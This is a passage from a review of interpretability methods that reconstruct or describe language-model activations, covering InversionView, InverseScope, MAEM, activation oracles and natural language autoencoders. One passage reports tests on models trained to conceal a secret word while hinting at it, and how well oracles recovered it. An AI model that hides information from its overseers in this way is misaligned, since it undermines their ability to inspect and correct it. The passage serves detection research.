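The disagreements concern heads 0.1, 0.10 and 5.9. Wang and colleagues believed 0.1 and 0.10 copy the position of the earlier "John" to the second "John". They inferred this from where the heads attend, and said they had not checked what the heads write. InversionView's samples for these two heads share the repeated name rather than the position of its first occurrence.

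Both accounts could be partly right, because a head can encode a name that the circuit doesn't use. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads that detect repetition with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions. This had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition heads, while changing the positions had at least 88% of that effect. These tests patched several heads together, so they don't isolate the contribution of head 0.1. They do suggest that this part of the circuit depends little on the name in the head's output. Patching head 0.1 alone, once with a changed name and once with a changed position, would help settle the question.

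Only head 5.9 seemed to encode almost nothing. Its samples have different names in different orders, and share at most something about the sentence template. Yet Wang and colleagues found that patching this head affected the answer by changing how the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Huang and colleagues suspect the mismatch comes from their own set of valid inputs, in which every sentence repeats one of two names.

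The contrast sentences used in the earlier work support this explanation. Wang and colleagues took their replacement activations from sentences with three different names, none repeated. If head 5.9 signals that a name has been repeated, its output would change in that experiment but stay nearly constant across InversionView's samples. That would explain why the earlier experiment found an effect and InversionView did not. A direct test would be to add sentences with no repeated name to the valid inputs and measure whether their activations at head 5.9 are far from the original.

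A narrow set of inputs can also make a reading less precise while it still seems informative. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied the same circuit and found that the position signal depends on whether the repeated name comes before or after the word "and". The sentence templates for the name task join the two names with "and", so a name that comes before the other name also comes before "and". The samples for head 7.3 are therefore consistent with a signal for position relative to either the other name or "and". Telling these apart would require valid inputs that introduce the names in another way, such as "Mary went to the store with John".

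## Larger models and rival ways of reading activations

The largest model that Huang and colleagues probed was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how it completes factual statements such as "LGA 775 is created by", where LGA 775 is a processor socket and the answer is "Intel". They wanted to test whether InversionView still gives readable results at this size, and did not try to explain the whole computation.

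### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Each statement has a subject (LGA 775), a relation ("is created by") and an attribute that the model has to recall (Intel). A decoder that serves more sites has more to learn, so Huang and colleagues limited theirs to 25 attention heads from the upper half of the network. They chose the heads that most often contributed substantially to the residual stream at the last token, measured on about 1,000 facts that the model completes correctly. They then generated samples for 200 of those facts.

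Six of the heads almost always encode the relation when they encode anything. For one prompt, all the inside samples for one of these heads contained "developed by". Five other heads encode the subject, and the remaining 14 encode the subject for some prompts and the relation for others. The subject information can be quite abstract. In one case the samples mentioned Cebu, a city in the Philippines, and GMA, a Philippine broadcaster, so the reading was "related to the Philippines".

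This information was often not what the prompt required. For a prompt that ended in "owned by", one head encoded "related to audio". For a prompt whose answer was soccer, another head encoded soccer, but its nearest sample was about which language someone speaks, so the head would apparently have retrieved soccer whatever the relation. The heads generally seem to retrieve a subject's main attribute, which is sometimes the right answer.

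Earlier work by Mor Geva and colleagues suggested that the model uses the relation to extract the requested attribute from the subject. Huang and colleagues favor a simpler explanation, in which the model adds up independent contributions from its heads. When the subject is LGA 775, some heads promote words related to it, such as "chip", "hardware" and "Intel", while others promote words that fit the relation, such as "Apple", "Nintendo" and "Intel". "Intel" is the only one of these words that both groups promote. The simpler explanation could also account for the earlier evidence, which came from whole attention layers, where the contributions of many heads are already combined. But heads outside the chosen 25 may still retrieve the requested attribute directly.

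The samples also exposed a factual error in GPT-2 XL. One activation appeared to encode "related to Canada". Its ε-preimage included York University, which is in Toronto, and excluded the University of York, which is in England, but it also included "U of York". When Huang and colleagues prompted the model with "U of York is located in", the twelve most likely next tokens included "Toronto" and "Canada". With the full name, they included "Yorkshire" and "England".

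These readings use the wider threshold of ε = 0.25. A search without the decoder could help show whether close neighbors are scarce or the decoder fails to find them. Huang and colleagues had collected between 0.6 and 2.6 million sentences for each head. If these include close neighbors that the decoder never generates, the decoder is at fault. Finding none would be less informative, because the collection might not contain the matching text.

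### A better decoder and a score for readings

Luo and colleagues tried to improve the decoder in InverseScope, first posted in June 2025. Their decoder receives the activation through additional control layers instead of an extra token. The rest of the decoder is GPT-2 small, whatever the size of the probed model. The control layers' value weights start at zero, so at first these layers add nothing and the decoder works as an ordinary language model. It gradually learns to use the activation during training.

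On the name task, this reduced the average share of samples outside the ε-preimage from 10.2% with InversionView to 3.5%, and the share for the worst head from 60.5% to 31.7%. These figures come from the September 2025 version of the paper, which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters. The July 2026 revision extends the method to 14 billion parameters and again finds that control layers produce usable samples more efficiently than an extra token does.

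InverseScope also scores proposed readings by how often the samples have the same label as the query input. For a labeling function $g$, which might return the recipient's name, this feature consistency rate is

$$\mathrm{FCR}_g(z^q)=\Pr_{x\sim p(x\mid z^q)}\big[\,g(x)=g(x^q)\,\big]$$

Here $x^q$ is the query input, and $p(x\mid z^q)$ is the distribution from which the decoder draws samples for the query activation $z^q$. If the recipient is Justin in the query and in 95 of 100 samples, the estimated rate is 95%. Averaging over many queries gives a rate for the site.

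The rate needs to be compared with a baseline, such as how often two randomly chosen valid inputs have the same label. A rate of 50% would be strong evidence that a site encodes one name out of hundreds, but no evidence that it encodes which of two names came first. A property that every valid input shares, such as having a repeated name in the name task, scores 100% even at a site that doesn't encode it.

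Luo and colleagues used the rate to study how Google's Gemma-2-2B model learns a translation task from a few examples in its prompt. They scored two functions at each attention layer, one for the task (such as English to French) and one for the word to translate. Neither had a consistently high rate in the first 13 layers. The task became detectable around layer 13, and the word around layer 16. Between those layers, the residual stream contains the task without the word. This could explain why earlier researchers found that patching an activation from certain middle layers transfers the task to another prompt, while patching one from later layers transfers a specific answer.

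InverseScope works reliably only on inputs of up to a few dozen tokens, and a person still has to propose the functions.

### Training for the closest match

The Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM) of De Schamphelaere and colleagues brings the approach to a model of 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.6-27B. It starts as a copy of that model and first learns to generate text from a given vector, much as InversionView's decoder does. Reinforcement learning then rewards it according to the score

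$$s(v,x)=\max_t\,\cos\big(v,h_t(x)\big)$$

where $v$ is the given vector, $x$ is the generated text and $h_t(x)$ is the activation that the original Qwen model computes at token $t$. During training, the score covers only the last 16 tokens. Because the score depends only on the direction of $v$, the method does not need an activation from a real input. It can also interpret a sparse autoencoder feature or a steering vector, which researchers add to the residual stream to push a model's output toward some concept.

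De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested MAEM on activations from 400 passages it had not seen. They subtracted the average activation from both vectors before computing the cosine, since activations in the residual stream share a large component. A single MAEM text reached an average cosine of 0.80, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best match from a corpus of 10 million tokens reached only 0.60. Close matches can therefore exist even when a search of a large corpus fails to find them, though some of MAEM's matches may be paraphrases of the original passage.

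Because this cosine compares whole residual-stream vectors, Huang and Hahn's method of splitting the space into subspaces could help here too.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested MAEM on 512 features from a sparse autoencoder that it had not trained on, and 6.5% of them stayed inactive on all 64 texts it generated for each feature. With eight texts per feature, the failure rate was 11.3%. MAEM failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of those related to topics. Texts that activate these features do exist, since a language model that saw examples from the corpus could write them. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone does not specify the context in which such a feature becomes active. If so, other methods that read one direction at a time should have trouble with the same features.

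The low diversity of MAEM's texts also makes them harder to interpret. In an ε-preimage, the details that vary between samples show what the activation doesn't encode. A detail may appear in MAEM's texts only because it raises the cosine slightly, so the reader can't tell which details matter.

The results for sparse autoencoder features are consistent with this. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from a set of examples, then tested whether the description could be used to identify new passages that activate the feature. This worked for 38% of the passages with descriptions based on MAEM's texts and 71% with descriptions based on corpus examples. The MAEM-based descriptions were better for ruling out passages that don't activate the feature, so they were accurate but too narrow. Choosing a more varied subset of MAEM's texts did not close the gap. A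 reward that treated every text within ε as equally good would be closer to InversionView's goal, but it would need a term for variety, because a model could otherwise get the full reward by repeating one text.

### Methods that answer in words

Some newer methods describe an activation directly. An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples, with tasks that included answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying text and predicting the words before or after the given activations.

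They then tested the oracles on models that had learned to conceal information. Twenty of these gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. The word was absent from the prompts, so the oracle could not have found it by reconstructing the text. Oracles are often wrong, and because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty, they answer even when their confidence is low.

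A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a description, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the probed model and first train on summaries written by Claude. Further training then minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction $\hat h$. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

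$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders, for three Claude models, reached 0.6 to 0.8.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared MAEM with an autoencoder of this kind on the same Qwen model:

| Test | MAEM | Natural language autoencoder | Corpus search |
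|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors for 334 text concepts | 95.8% | 92.8% | 61.4% |
| Steering vectors for 119 behaviors | 83.7% | 85.7% | 51.3% |
| Unstated concept in a short passage | 28.4% | 48.0% | 8.8% |
| Unstated link in a factual prompt | 50.0% | 81.5% | 31.5% |

For the steering vectors, a language model read eight texts and chose the concept from ten options. MAEM and the autoencoder did about equally well. The last two rows show how often the right word appeared in at least one of eight texts. One factual prompt began a statement about the state flag featuring a large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair". The unstated link was therefore "bear".

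The autoencoder's texts were about four times as long as MAEM's, which gave them more chances to include the right word. De Schamphelaere and colleagues therefore also used a language model to judge whether the texts named the concept, and subtracted its rate of yes answers for a wrong concept. The autoencoder still scored higher on factual prompts, 70.7% to 51.1%, but the difference on short passages was no longer clear. An advantage on unstated links makes sense, because a description can name the bear, while a text can produce a similar activation without using the word.

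The autoencoder's descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description referred to a specific chronicle that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and that a claim was more reliable if it recurred at several nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

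Editing a description can test whether it captures something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the description of an activation from before the second line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and made related changes, such as replacing carrots with cheese. They reconstructed activations from both versions and used the difference to steer the model. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

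### The activation or the describer's own knowledge

A description of an activation can be true even if its information didn't come from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model that has had no extra training for the task. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), from which activation oracles developed, trains a model to answer questions about activations.

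Li and colleagues first tested LIT and Patchscopes on six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. Llama 3.1 8B also scored 64% when given only the original text and the question. In a second experiment, they trained a model to reconstruct the text from the text's activations and had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. This matched or beat LIT at the same layer on four of the six sets. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a method reads anything beyond the input text.

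Li and colleagues then trained the probed model on biographies of invented people, giving it knowledge that the describing model lacked. In one version, the facts fit stereotypes associated with the names, and LIT identified the person's country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. With invented names and invented attributes, both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

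The reverse experiment, in which only the describing model had learned about the invented people, is the most direct evidence that descriptions can come from the describing model's own knowledge. A faithful description of the probed model's activations should contain no facts about these people, yet accuracy across the six attributes ranged from 12% to 45% for LIT and from 24% to 50% for Patchscopes. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses probably explain some of this accuracy, especially for Patchscopes, which gets credit if any of its many outputs is right, but they are less likely to explain LIT's 45%.

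The study did not test activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues, responding to an earlier version, tested their oracles on their own set of shuffled biographies. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with it, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. They also questioned whether the activations contained the facts in a robust form, because the probed models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Oracles can apparently retrieve some knowledge that isn't in the text, but with accuracy this low, a single answer is weak evidence.

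Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that an oracle could answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, make this step visible by having one model reconstruct the text from an activation and a separate model answer questions using only the reconstruction. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about the main idea was 62.5%, compared with 45.4% for the best competing method, though the comparison did not include natural language autoencoders. The reconstructions were often repetitive. The tests also measure how well the method recovers the original text, so they don't show whether it can reveal the model's own knowledge.

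InversionView's decoder also has knowledge of its own, but the distance check determines which inputs match. This is how "U of York" ended up among the Canadian examples. A person or language model summarizing the samples can still add outside knowledge to the description. One way to check a summary is to write new inputs that fit it and run them through the probed model. If they fall outside the ε-preimage, the summary has left out something that the activation encodes.
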